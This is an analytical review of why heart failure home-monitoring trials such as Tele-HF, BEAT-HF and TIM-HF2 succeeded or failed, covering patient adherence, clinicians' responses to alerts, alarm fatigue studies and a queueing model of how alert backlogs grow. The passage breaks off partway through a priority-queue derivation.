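Low adherence is probably the most popular explanation among heart failure specialists. Ong and colleagues call it "a critical factor". *In-Home Cardiovascular Monitoring System for Heart Failure* (2019) applies it to both trials, though it confuses BEAT-HF with a trial of a nerve-stimulating device that has almost the same name. The American College of Cardiology's *The Future of Telehealth in HF* (2017) reports that adherence fell by nearly half within the first 30 days of both trials. That does not match the trials' own data. Tele-HF's decline took 26 weeks, and BEAT-HF patients completed a larger share of their coaching calls later in the trial.

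Tele-HF's results do not rule out a real benefit diluted by non-use. Suppose monitoring reduced deaths and readmissions by 15% in the half of patients who kept using it and did nothing for the others. If both halves had the same risk, the overall reduction would be 7.5%, or about 3.9 percentage points. That is just inside the trial's confidence interval, which extends to a 4.0-point reduction, although the observed difference slightly favoured usual care.

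Haynes, Tancredi and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, analyzed the 538 BEAT-HF patients who had sent at least three weight readings. These patients sent a reading on 53.3% of the days when they were alive and out of hospital. They sent readings least often in the first week and most often between days 26 and 60, perhaps because they needed time to recover and set up the equipment. They also sent readings less often at weekends and in December.

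Haynes and colleagues then compared weeks when each patient weighed themselves more often with weeks when they did so less often. Each extra day of weighing in one week was associated with a 10% lower rate of hospitalisation, emergency visits or death in the next, and a 19% lower rate of death alone. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation*, a 2023 review, treats this analysis as evidence that compliance strongly influences outcomes.

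Haynes and colleagues thought telemonitoring was unlikely to have caused the difference. A patient who feels weak may not get onto the scale, and one who stops weighing may also have stopped taking medicines or restricting salt. If so, a missing weight is an early sign of trouble, and they recommend that alert systems react to it. BEAT-HF's nurses did phone patients who stopped transmitting, but Ong and colleagues do not report how soon, so the trial does not show whether prompt calls about missing data would help.

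Other trials had better adherence and still found no benefit. Black and colleagues cite TIM-HF, a German trial in which adherence was 81% over a median of 26 months and deaths did not fall. *Telemedicine in heart failure*, a 2018 review, describes two more. In the WISH trial, patients whose scales sent their weight to the clinic complied 75% of the time on average, but did no better than patients who weighed themselves without sending the results. The MCCD trial also found no benefit despite very good adherence.

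The review suggests instead that Tele-HF's recorded voice may have put patients off, as do Black and colleagues. BEAT-HF gave patients a nurse they knew by name, yet about half of them sent data on no more than half of the days.

Non-use also weakens the case that too many alerts caused the failures, because patients who send no readings cannot cross a threshold. If every BEAT-HF patient had sent readings daily, the nurses would have had considerably more crossings to investigate. A programme that improves adherence should therefore expect more alerts.

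### Did the alerts lead to treatment?

An alert helps only if it leads to useful action. Two cardiologists, Marvin Konstam and Akshay Desai, debated home monitoring in *Circulation* in February 2012, as HealthExec's *Circ* reports. Desai argued that it did not improve outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Home Monitoring Should Be the Central Element in an Effective Program* (2012) summarises the case in favour, which holds that a successful programme must prescribe and carry out a treatment plan as well as transmit and analyse data.

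BEAT-HF was not directly integrated with the practices that cared for its patients, which Ong and colleagues list as a limitation. They cite an editorial by Desai and Stevenson, published alongside Tele-HF, for the view that monitoring depends heavily on how well practices integrate it. The steps that Black and colleagues set out for BEAT-HF's nurses do not include changing a drug dose.

Tele-HF is a harder case. Kim and colleagues write that it had "no specified algorithms connecting signals with responses". This is correct in that the published protocol did not tell cardiologists what treatment to prescribe for a given weight gain. But it could wrongly suggest that practices were free to do nothing, when the protocol required them to contact the patient and document what they did.

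The data went to cardiologists, who could change treatment. Chaudhry and colleagues write that the cardiologists adjusted medicines, advised patients who had eaten unwisely and arranged office visits. Black and colleagues object that the cardiologist was often not the patient's regular physician. Nobody can say whether the cardiologists adjusted treatment after half of the variances or one in fifty, because there is no count of the changes.

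Specialists have since moved towards this explanation. Stevenson led a 2023 scientific statement on the lessons of the early trials. The American College of Cardiology's *Remote Monitoring For HF Management at Home* (2023) summarises its requirements for monitoring, which are signals that reflect the physiology of worsening heart failure, algorithms that link thresholds to treatment, and a team that can reach patients and respond. The Heart Failure Society of America (2026) likewise stresses linking devices, records and staff so that teams can respond in time. Remote monitoring did reduce deaths in TIM-HF2, a later German trial whose staff could change patients' medicines around the clock.

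### Were weight and symptoms poor warnings?

The explanation that fits both trials most easily is that the signals they monitored were not good enough. Each relied on daily weight and reported symptoms, with blood pressure and heart rate added in BEAT-HF. Ong and colleagues cite studies of implanted pressure sensors, which found that weight is a poor guide to the heart's filling pressure, which rises as fluid builds up. The abstract of the 2023 statement, *Remote Monitoring for Heart Failure Management at Home*, reports that tracking filling pressure or lung water has done the most to reduce hospitalisations. The WISH result also supports this explanation, since sending weights to the clinic made no difference even when patients complied.

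The Tele-HF counts are what one would expect from a weak signal and a fairly rare event. The system produced 29,163 variances, and 227 of the monitored patients returned to hospital for heart failure, which is about 128 variances per readmitted patient. Some variances may have prompted treatment that prevented an admission, so those not followed by one were not necessarily all false. But usual-care patients, who had no variances, returned for heart failure at the same rate, which suggests that the variances prevented few admissions or that other effects offset the benefit.

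Weak signals and excessive alerts both produce long lists of alerts that need no action, but they call for different remedies. If tired staff overlooked the alerts that mattered, a better filter could have found them in the same data. If patients deteriorated while their weight and symptoms looked normal, a filter would have had nothing to find, and staff would have missed the same admissions even with fewer alerts. Medical records might help in intermediate cases, for example by showing that a small weight gain followed a cut in diuretics (the drugs that remove excess fluid).

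A researcher could investigate this by checking, for each readmission, whether the system raised an alert in the week before, when someone answered it, and whether treatment changed. Readmissions with no earlier alert would suggest that the system failed to detect that patients were getting worse, while alerts that nobody answered promptly would suggest that staff were overloaded. If staff answered quickly and the patient was still readmitted, the more likely explanation would be that the treatment was inadequate or that treatment could not have prevented the readmission. Chaudhry and colleagues (Tele-HF) and Ong and colleagues (BEAT-HF) had readmission dates and alert records, but their papers do not report this analysis.

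## When has acting on alerts helped or harmed patients?

Tele-HF and BEAT-HF recorded little about what staff did after an alert. Other heart failure trials recorded the response or tested a specific one, and their results range from fewer deaths to more hospital admissions.

### TIM-HF2: a centre that reviewed every patient daily

*Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler et al., 2018) randomised 1,571 people in Germany who had been in hospital for heart failure within the previous year and did not have major depression. Half received only usual care. Every day, the others also sent their weight, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, a two-minute electrocardiogram (ECG) and a rating of their own health to a centre at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

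Four physicians and five nurses worked at the centre from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., seven days a week. Outside those hours, one physician was on call at the centre and another at home. All 765 patients who started the programme reported to the centre. Their data cover about 670 patient-years over nearly five years, so the centre followed about 140 patients on an average day, or roughly 16 for each member of the daytime team.

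Software compared the incoming data with fixed limits and put patients who had crossed one at the top of the staff's list. Several limits were stricter than BEAT-HF's, including a systolic pressure above 140 and a weight gain of more than 1 kg in a day. Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues later analysed the trial's data in *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation* (2024). Their figures show that, for each of three ECG limits, at least a quarter of the daily recordings fell outside the limit. Applied literally, the rules would have flagged a large share of patients every morning.

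The rules also ranked patients only moderately well. Their AUROC for predicting a heart failure admission within seven days was 0.727, and such an admission followed only 0.6% of daily transmissions. Hinrichs and colleagues simulated a centre that reviewed only the highest-ranked tenth of patients each day. Of the patients admitted for heart failure, it would have reviewed about 71% at least once in the week before admission. The real centre depended less on the ranking, because its staff reviewed every patient's data daily and used the list to decide whom to review first.

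Koehler and colleagues counted the staff's actions but not the readings that crossed a limit. The rates in the last column are based on the roughly 245,000 patient-days of data that Hinrichs and colleagues analysed.

| Action by the centre | Total | Per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|
| Case review by physicians and nurses | 38,694 | 158 |
| Contact with a patient to check key readings | 4,324 | 18 |
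| Change of medication | 3,546 | 14 |
| Telephone consultation between physician and patient | 1,535 | 6 |
| Unplanned hospital admission | 70 | 0.3 |
| Emergency department visit | 30 | 0.1 |

That amounts to about 22 case reviews, two or three calls about readings and two medication changes on an average day. The nurses also phoned each patient monthly for a structured interview, and staff contacted anyone whose data had not arrived within 24 hours. Of the 765 patients, 97% sent data on at least 70% of expected days.

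The centre's physicians worked towards preset targets, such as a systolic pressure below 140, and adjusted diuretics when weight or symptoms worsened. They agreed these changes with the patient's local doctor, who kept overall responsibility for treatment. The centre used a blood test every three months to assign patients to staff, with mainly physicians following those at high risk and nurses following the rest.

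Patients in the programme lost an average of 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, compared with 24.2 days in usual care. Deaths from any cause were 7.9 per 100 patient-years in the programme and 11.3 in usual care (hazard ratio 0.70, confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). The benefit disappeared within a year of the programme ending, which suggests it depended more on continuing attention than on lasting effects of the teaching or drug changes.

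The result is persuasive but not overwhelming. When Koehler and colleagues counted deaths up to day 393 for every patient, the ratio was 0.74 and the interval (0.54 to 1.02) included 1, which means no effect. Their main analysis left out 31 patients assigned to the programme, most of whom never started it, but only two assigned to usual care. NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, also called the results persuasive but noted that the description of usual care lacked detail and that the service would probably be expensive. The trial tested the whole programme at once, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from responding to readings and how much from the monthly calls, the teaching or the blood tests.

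### TIM-HF: the same kind of centre, more stable patients

The same group's earlier trial, TIM-HF, also had a physician available day and night, but this was not enough to save lives among its 710 patients. The death rate was 8.4 per 100 patient-years with monitoring and 8.7 without, according to *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure*.

The patients in TIM-HF were stable and already well treated. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* reports that 93% took a beta-blocker, so there may have been little left for the centre to improve. Koehler and colleagues later looked back at the 333 patients who had recently been in hospital and were not depressed. Over 12 months, the monitored patients in this subgroup lost 36% fewer days than the unmonitored ones. A subgroup chosen after the fact often shows a benefit by chance, so the researchers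 tested the finding on new patients in TIM-HF2, where the reduction was 26%.

Besides changing patient selection, TIM-HF2 added oxygen saturation, the quarterly blood test and new software. Its results still fit the idea that sicker patients have more to gain. The programme saved about ten days a year per patient among those whose blood test indicated high risk and fewer than four among those at low risk, although the relative reductions were similar.

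*Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) describes how Germany turned these findings into policy. Since 2020, its public health insurance has covered telemonitoring for high-risk patients whose hearts pump weakly, rather than for everyone with heart failure.

### DOT-HF: an alarm that sent patients to hospital

Some implanted defibrillators and pacemakers measure electrical resistance across the chest, which falls as fluid builds up in the lungs. The DOT-HF trial used this measurement to trigger patient alerts, which could be audible. After an alert, the patient saw a physician at the clinic, who checked the device's data, examined the patient and followed a standard treatment protocol. The review *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* reports that 168 patients had the alert and 167 did not, and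 that the trial stopped early because enrolment was slow.

In a randomized trial, the alert group had 60 unscheduled hospital admissions over about 15 months and the control group had 36, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.08 to 2.95). *Artificial intelligence and digital health for volume maintenance in hemodialysis patients* (Sandys, Sexton and O'Seaghdha, 2022) reports 250 outpatient visits in the alert group and 84 in the control group. There were 19 deaths with the alert and 15 without it, too few to tell whether it affected survival. Because of the random assignment, this is direct evidence that alerts can cause extra care with no sign of benefit, though it does not prove that each extra admission was unnecessary.

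The harm in DOT-HF came from what each alert led to, not from the number of alerts. The alert group averaged about 1.2 outpatient visits per patient-year, while BEAT-HF's patients averaged 26 threshold crossings in six months. But each DOT-HF alert brought a patient, probably a worried one, to see a physician in person, and the physician had to decide whether the device was right. There was roughly one extra admission for every seven extra visits. A phone call first, like those BEAT-HF's nurses made, might have spared some patients the visit.

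The Berlin centre also initiated 70 unplanned hospital admissions. Koehler and colleagues speculate that these prevented longer stays later, and the total number of days lost did fall. More admissions after an alert are therefore not always a sign of failure, but a programme that increases admissions should be able to show a benefit elsewhere.

### REM-HF and the problem of knowing what to do

In REM-HF, 1,650 people with various implanted devices received either usual care or active remote monitoring for an average of 2.8 years. Sandys and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 1.01 (0.87 to 1.18) for death or an unplanned cardiovascular admission. Only 4.8% of patients dropped out and adherence was high, so lack of use cannot explain the result. Staff reviewed the data on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm, and this neither helped nor harmed patients.

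Sandys and colleagues suspect that clinicians did not know how to interpret the data. They cite a simulation by Gyllensten and colleagues, who applied three alert rules to home measurements from 91 people with heart failure and asked health professionals how they would respond to each alert. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.3 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The professionals disregarded up to half of the alerts from chest resistance, possibly because they were unfamiliar with the measurement. They may also have been right to disregard them, since the best rule had a positive predictive value of only 10.9%.

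Clear treatment targets may help. In a study of 1,200 people with a sensor in the lung artery, cited by Sandys and colleagues, clinicians had target pressures and a standard way of reaching them. Heart failure admissions fell from 1.25 to 0.54 per patient-year. The study had no control group, and doctors tend to offer such a sensor after a bad year, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. An earlier randomised trial of pressure-guided treatment, cited by Koehler and colleagues, provides better evidence and also found fewer readmissions.

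### OptiLink: did contacting patients make the difference?

OptiLink enrolled 1,002 people at 65 German centres and used the same kind of chest measurement as DOT-HF, but sent the alerts to the clinic. Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*, report no significant reduction in deaths and cardiovascular admissions overall. In a later analysis of the trial, patients whom staff had contacted appropriately after an alert did much better than those in usual care (hazard ratio 0.61, 0.39 to 0.95). Calvanese and colleagues conclude that the benefit of monitoring depends less on the technology than on a timely response.

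That conclusion may be correct, but the analysis is weak evidence for it. The trial randomised patients to monitoring or usual care, but did not randomise who got a prompt phone call. Patients who answer the phone, keep appointments and attend a well-run clinic are easier to reach, and would probably do better with or without an alert.

Timing adds another bias. Suppose an alert arrives on Monday and the nurse plans to call on Thursday. A patient admitted to hospital on Tuesday never gets the call, so the admission counts against the uncontacted group. Only patients who stay out of hospital until Thursday can join the contacted group. This is called immortal time bias, and it can make calls look protective even when they have no effect.

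The overall result is another reason for doubt. If monitoring as a whole made little difference and the contacted patients did 39% better than patients in usual care, the other monitored patients probably did worse than patients in usual care. An unanswered alert could hardly harm a patient that much. More likely, sicker or less reachable patients ended up in the uncontacted group.

IN-TIME is better evidence because it randomised 664 people with implanted devices and tested monitoring together with the response to alerts. Spethmann and colleagues describe how the devices sent data every day. When something looked abnormal, heart failure nurses asked patients about symptoms, then discussed treatment with physicians. Of the monitored patients, 3.0% died, compared with 8.2% of those without monitoring. There were only about 37 deaths in total, so the true effect could be much smaller. The device's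 manufacturer also paid for the trial. Heart failure admissions did not differ significantly. The alerts also covered heart rhythm and device faults, so correcting those problems may have saved more lives than detecting fluid did.

### Sending hospital alerts to a rapid response team

A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* tested a change in who receives an alert, though on hospital wards. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into its records software. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). When a patient's score passed 60, an automatic message went to the phones of the rapid response team, which assesses patients who are getting worse.

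According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group had first tested how often the alert fired and for whom, and adjusted it because it was too sensitive. It then chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending physician, and extended the system from one hospital to all 11.

The study covered 23,132 patients. Among those with scores above 60, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after it. The share of these high-risk patients with a recorded team evaluation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so most still had none despite the automatic messages. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

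Headlines such as Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* slightly overstate the result. The 18% is the drop in the odds of death after adjusting for patients' risk. When about a fifth of patients die, 18% lower odds means roughly 14% fewer deaths. Without adjustment, the odds fell by about 24%, so part of that drop came from differences between the patients treated before and after the system was introduced.

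A comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes. Hospitals may have improved for unrelated reasons, and RWJBarnabas was finishing its move to Epic's records system at about the same time. The analysis also includes only patients whose score passed 60. If nurses recorded observations more often after the rollout, the score could have picked up brief or mild problems it would have missed before. Adding those patients to the high-risk group would lower its death rate even if the same people died.

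The researchers do not credit the score alone, and RWJBarnabas Health attributes the result to staff training, greater awareness and the alerts working together. The adjusted result supports this, since it implies about one death avoided for every four extra evaluations, a remarkably high rate if the evaluations were the only cause.

DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports that such a system at Duke University Hospital sends 8.7 notifications a day to the nurse in charge of the hospital's response team. DIHI's total of 3,966 notifications since May 2025 implies closer to 12 a day, but a dedicated team could manage either number.

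*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested alerts from the same Epic score on 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, using a stronger design. The design, regression discontinuity, compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly alike except that only the first group triggers the alert. The alert prompted nurses and physicians to discuss the patient. It was associated with a 10.4 percentage point drop in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

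This study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas credited its success partly to more team evaluations. Both are defensible, because a call can mean that staff noticed a patient's decline early or that they let it go too far. Counts of staff actions alone therefore cannot show whether an alert helped, and deaths are a safer measure.

### What the pooled results add

Reviews that combine many trials have found larger benefits than most large trials. The 2015 Cochrane review, which *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* summarises, found 20% fewer deaths and 29% fewer heart failure admissions with home telemonitoring. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* cites an earlier pooled estimate of 34% fewer deaths, but notes that later, larger trials often found no significant difference. It suggests that those trials were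 closer to ordinary practice and less subject to publication bias.

*Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* (Szukalska, Karczewska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 articles published up to June 2025, including several meta-analyses. Most found fewer heart failure admissions, with reductions of about 20% to 35% in some high-risk groups, but the effect on deaths was inconsistent. Programmes that adjusted treatment promptly did better than those that mainly collected data.

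That last pattern agrees with TIM-HF2 and IN-TIME, but it has the same weakness as the OptiLink analysis. Programmes with an active response also tend to have more staff, more specialised clinics and more carefully chosen patients. Szukalska and colleagues searched a single database and did not formally assess the risk of bias, so their review cannot separate the effect of the response from these other differences.

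### Volume, staffing, authority and the choice of patients

None of these trials randomised the number of alerts, so they cannot directly show how alert volume affects patients. They do show that volume alone does not predict the outcome. The Berlin centre evaluated more than a million measurements and its patients lived longer, while patients in DOT-HF had more admissions even though the trial produced few alerts.

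Authority to treat appears to be necessary for an alert to help, but it is not enough. DOT-HF's physicians had that authority and a protocol, but they were responding to a poor signal. The Berlin physicians had several signals and daily contact with the patient, and they could slightly change a drug dose and check the result the next morning. An in-person visit prompted by one alarm offers fewer chances to correct a mistake.

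Staff contact may help even without transmitted readings. *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* reports that in TEN-HMS, a 2005 trial, patients survived an average of 303 out of 360 days with home telemonitoring, 307 with telephone support from a nurse, and 263 with usual care. The German INH trial used nurses' phone calls without automatic transmission. Its combined outcome of death or readmission did not improve, but deaths fell, with an odds ratio of 0.63 (0.42 to 0.96). Some of the benefit credited to alerts may therefore come from a nurse who calls regularly and notices when something is wrong.

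Which patients are monitored affects both the benefit and the workload. Patients who have recently been in hospital have more events to prevent, which also raises the PPV of their alerts. TIM-HF's neutral result suggests that even a well-staffed service may achieve little for stable patients, whose false alerts would still take up staff time.

TIM-HF2 is weaker evidence about large programmes because its staff had so much time for each patient. At Berlin's ratio of staff to patients, the hypothetical vendor with 7,000 patients would need about 450 daytime staff, 200 of them physicians. A company that copied the devices and alert rules but hired a tenth as many people would offer a different treatment from the one that reduced deaths in the trial.

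## What happens to the response when there are too many alerts?

A monitoring company with a tenth of the Berlin centre's staff would still have to deal with every alert its software raised. Its response could get worse for two separate reasons. Nurses who have handled hundreds of false alerts may expect the next one to be false too, and check it late or carelessly. Alerts may also wait because nurses are still busy with earlier ones, which would happen even if the nurses never grew tired.

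How much attention staff give to alerts probably depends mostly on PPV, while how long alerts wait depends on alert volume relative to staff time. A clinic that receives ten alerts a day, nine of them false, has no queue, but its nurse has good reason to stop trusting the software. If a vendor receives thousands of accurate alerts a day and has too few nurses, alerts wait in a long queue even though the nurses have no reason to distrust them.

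### Alarm fatigue at the hospital bedside

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many earlier ones needed no action. Most of the evidence comes from hospital monitors, which sound an alarm when a vital sign crosses a limit. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* describes the typical behaviour as responding late, turning down the volume or switching alarms off.

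The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about the problem in 2013. Its database of serious incidents listed 98 involving alarms between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, and its 2014 safety goals required hospitals to make their alarm systems safer, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher. The reports don't measure how often staff miss alarms, and when nobody answered an alarm, investigators still have to infer why.

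For *Intensive care unit alarms* (Siebig, Kuhls and colleagues, 2010), an experienced physician reviewed video from 982 hours of intensive care and judged 5,934 alarms, about six an hour. Only 885 (15%) were clinically relevant. About 40% did not correctly reflect the patient's condition, mostly because somebody was handling the patient or the equipment. The remaining 45% or so were accurate but unimportant. The study shows why nurses might stop paying attention to alarms, but it did not measure how quickly they responded.

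In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues timed nurses' responses to alarms. They noted that little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at a Philadelphia hospital, for 210 hours in all. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 87.1% of clinical alarms were non-actionable, compared with 99.0% on the general ward.

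The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until nurses had answered half | Intensive care: minutes until they had answered 90% | Ward: minutes until nurses had answered half | Ward: minutes until they had answered 90% |
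|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

A statistical model of the same data estimated a response time of 2.8 minutes in the least exposed intensive care group and 8.5 minutes in the most exposed. On the ward, the estimate rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. In the observed ward data, the median response was slightly faster in the most exposed group than in the others, but one alarm in ten in that group took more than an hour to answer. If that pattern is real, the typical response changed little while the slowest responses became much slower, which an average would partly hide. The most exposed groups were small, with only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care.

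Alarm fatigue is one explanation for the slower responses. Another is that a child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours is often on a busy ward with a busy nurse. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. The nurse may also have been right to wait, since someone who has checked the same loose sensor many times has good reason to finish another task first.

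The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an analysis that considered several factors together. Nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, had only one patient or had already answered an alarm from that child, and slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift. The article does not list the number of recent non-actionable alarms among the factors linked to response time.

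Nurses answered the 50 actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The average for alarms in general was seven minutes according to the hospital and 10.4 according to HealthExec. It seems the nurses could often tell which alarms mattered. If so, ignoring most alarms is partly a skill, and a long average response time does not show that patients are in danger.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish cognitive overload from desensitisation, which writers on the subject often merge. In cognitive overload, a clinician has too much work, or work that is too complex, to pick out the informative alerts, while in desensitisation, a clinician reacts less to an alert after seeing it many times. Extra staff should relieve overload, but a desensitised nurse might still dismiss alerts on a quiet day. The faster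 responses of new nurses in Philadelphia fit desensitisation, though new nurses may also be less able to tell which alarms can wait.

Newer reviews add many studies but few measurements of behaviour. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) included 13 studies regardless of quality, and much of its evidence is self-reported by nurses. In one study, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some hospitals had switched alarms off because earlier alarms had exhausted the nurses. These counts don't show how large the effect is, but they suggest the problem is real.

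### Does it happen to a nurse working through a list?

Reviewing home readings is very different from responding to bedside alarms. A bedside alarm interrupts the nurse and may stop by itself, while an alert on a list stays there until somebody closes it. The list can record who closed each alert and when, so a supervisor can see, for example, that one waited six hours. Alerts on a list also reach the nurse more slowly. The children filmed in the 2015 study produced about 18 alarms an hour, excluding one extreme case, while a nurse who spends ten minutes on each home alert can handle at most six an hour.

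On the other hand, a remote monitoring nurse cannot look through a window to check on the patient. The Philadelphia nurses may have relied on such clues to reach the actionable alarms within a minute, and a nurse who has only a number and a name may be worse at telling which alerts are urgent. The hospital results therefore make fatigue plausible in home monitoring but don't show how large it would be.

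The best evidence on how clinicians respond to home readings comes from a blood pressure programme at a Philadelphia family practice. *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients* (Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues, 2022) covers 552 alerts about 162 patients. The programme sent an alert only when at least three of a patient's last ten readings were too high, or when one reading reached 180 systolic or 110 diastolic. Each alert included five to ten recent readings.

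Clinicians acted on 343 of the 552 alerts (62.1%), after an average of 3.2 days. For the other 209, the records show no change in the patient's care. Two physicians read those records to find out why. In 13 cases the clinician had written down a reason, such as an appointment due soon. In another 106 the physicians could infer one, for example that the readings were falling or that a new drug had not yet had time to work. That left 90 alerts, or 16% of the total, with no apparent reason for inaction.

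Van Steenkiste and colleagues, who studied the Rotterdam programme, cite Lee and colleagues' response rate of roughly 60% in a passage about alert fatigue. Lee and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and the low number of alerts makes it an unlikely cause of the missing responses. Even if every alert had gone to the practice's 27 primary care clinicians, each would have received about 20 in 15 months. In the second half of the study, the programme sent alerts to a pool of nurses instead, after the clinicians asked for a change. The clinicians did receive many other messages through the same records system, so they may have been tired of messages in general. But the study mostly shows that a sizeable minority of alerts gets no response even when there are few alerts, and that not responding is often reasonable.

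Asking staff whether they feel overwhelmed may not show whether too many alerts have weakened their response. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study from 2026, some participants said they felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on those alerts. A team that ignores its monitoring software could therefore report little fatigue.

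### Why queues grow before staff reach their limit

Suppose alerts reach a single nurse at an average rate of λ an hour, and the nurse can complete an average of μ an hour. The simplest model of a queue assumes that alerts arrive at random and that handling times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones. The mean time from an alert's arrival to its completion is then

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula follows in three steps.

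1. Write pₙ for the share of time when n alerts are on the list, including the one the nurse is handling. Over a long period, the list grows from n to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n, so λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁. Each share is therefore λ/μ times the one before. Call this ratio ρ, which is also the share of the nurse's time that alerts take up.
2. Since the shares add up to 1, pₙ = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number of alerts on the list is ρ/(1 − ρ).
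3. That average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an alert stays on the list, a general result known as Little's law. Dividing ρ/(1 − ρ) by λ gives 1/(μ − λ).

If an alert takes five minutes on average, the service rate μ is 12 alerts an hour. Van Steenkiste and colleagues also assumed five minutes for an alert that needs only administrative handling.

| Alerts an hour | Share of the nurse's time in use | Mean time to completion | Average number on the list | Share completed within an hour |
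|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 | 95% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 | 63% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 | 39% |

Going from 9 alerts an hour to 11 triples the delay, and going from 11 to 11.5 doubles it again. The nurse in the last row still has a few spare minutes in an average hour, but they come when no alerts are waiting and can't be saved for the next rush. The last column matters most for a service that promises to contact patients within an hour, as Sentinel's emergency level does. To keep that promise 95% of the time, this nurse can accept only about nine alerts an hour, not twelve.

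False alerts take as much time as correct ones. Suppose 4.5 correct alerts arrive every hour. With a PPV of 50%, the nurse receives nine alerts an hour and completes each one an average of 20 minutes after it arrives. If the PPV falls to 39%, the nurse receives 11.5 alerts an hour and the average delay rises to two hours, although the software has found the same patients.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. If every alert took exactly five minutes, the mean time at 11 alerts an hour would be about 33 minutes, because long calls would no longer delay the others. The averages also apply only to a queue that has been running for a long time. If a nurse started an eight-hour shift with an empty list, the shift would end before delays at 11 or 11.5 alerts an hour reached those levels.

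Other features of home monitoring make waits longer than the model predicts. Many patients take their readings soon after waking, so alerts bunch together in the morning. In some programmes nobody reviews readings at weekends. If 60 alerts are waiting on Monday and nine more arrive every working hour, a nurse who completes twelve an hour shortens the list by only three an hour and needs 20 working hours to clear it. The nurse would not catch up until Wednesday, even though new alerts take up only 75% of capacity.

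Nurses can resolve alerts sooner if they share a list. Two nurses with separate lists and 11 alerts an hour each would resolve an alert an average of an hour after it arrived. If they worked from one list, the average would fall to about 31 minutes, because neither would be idle while the other had alerts waiting. Large vendors can therefore run closer to full capacity than small practices, provided their nurses can handle each other's patients.

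Hurried reviews can also hide a backlog. A nurse who falls behind may start closing alerts after one minute instead of five. The queue and the response times then get shorter, but the nurse may be missing problems. A programme that tracks only how fast staff close alerts would record this as an improvement.

### Putting emergencies first

The obvious remedy is to handle emergencies first. *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* describes a home blood pressure programme that sent dangerously high or low readings directly to a nurse practitioner and persistent but milder elevations to a pool of nurses.

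The queue model can show how much this helps. Let λ₁ be the number of emergency alerts an hour and ρ₁ = λ₁/μ. If the nurse finishes the alert in hand and then always takes the oldest emergency, the mean times to completion are

Emergencies: 1/μ + (ρ/μ)/(1 − ρ₁)

All other alerts: 1/μ + (ρ/μ)/[(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

ρ/μ is the average time a new alert waits for the nurse to finish the current one. In the table, the total stays at 11 alerts an hour and only the number labeled as emergencies changes.

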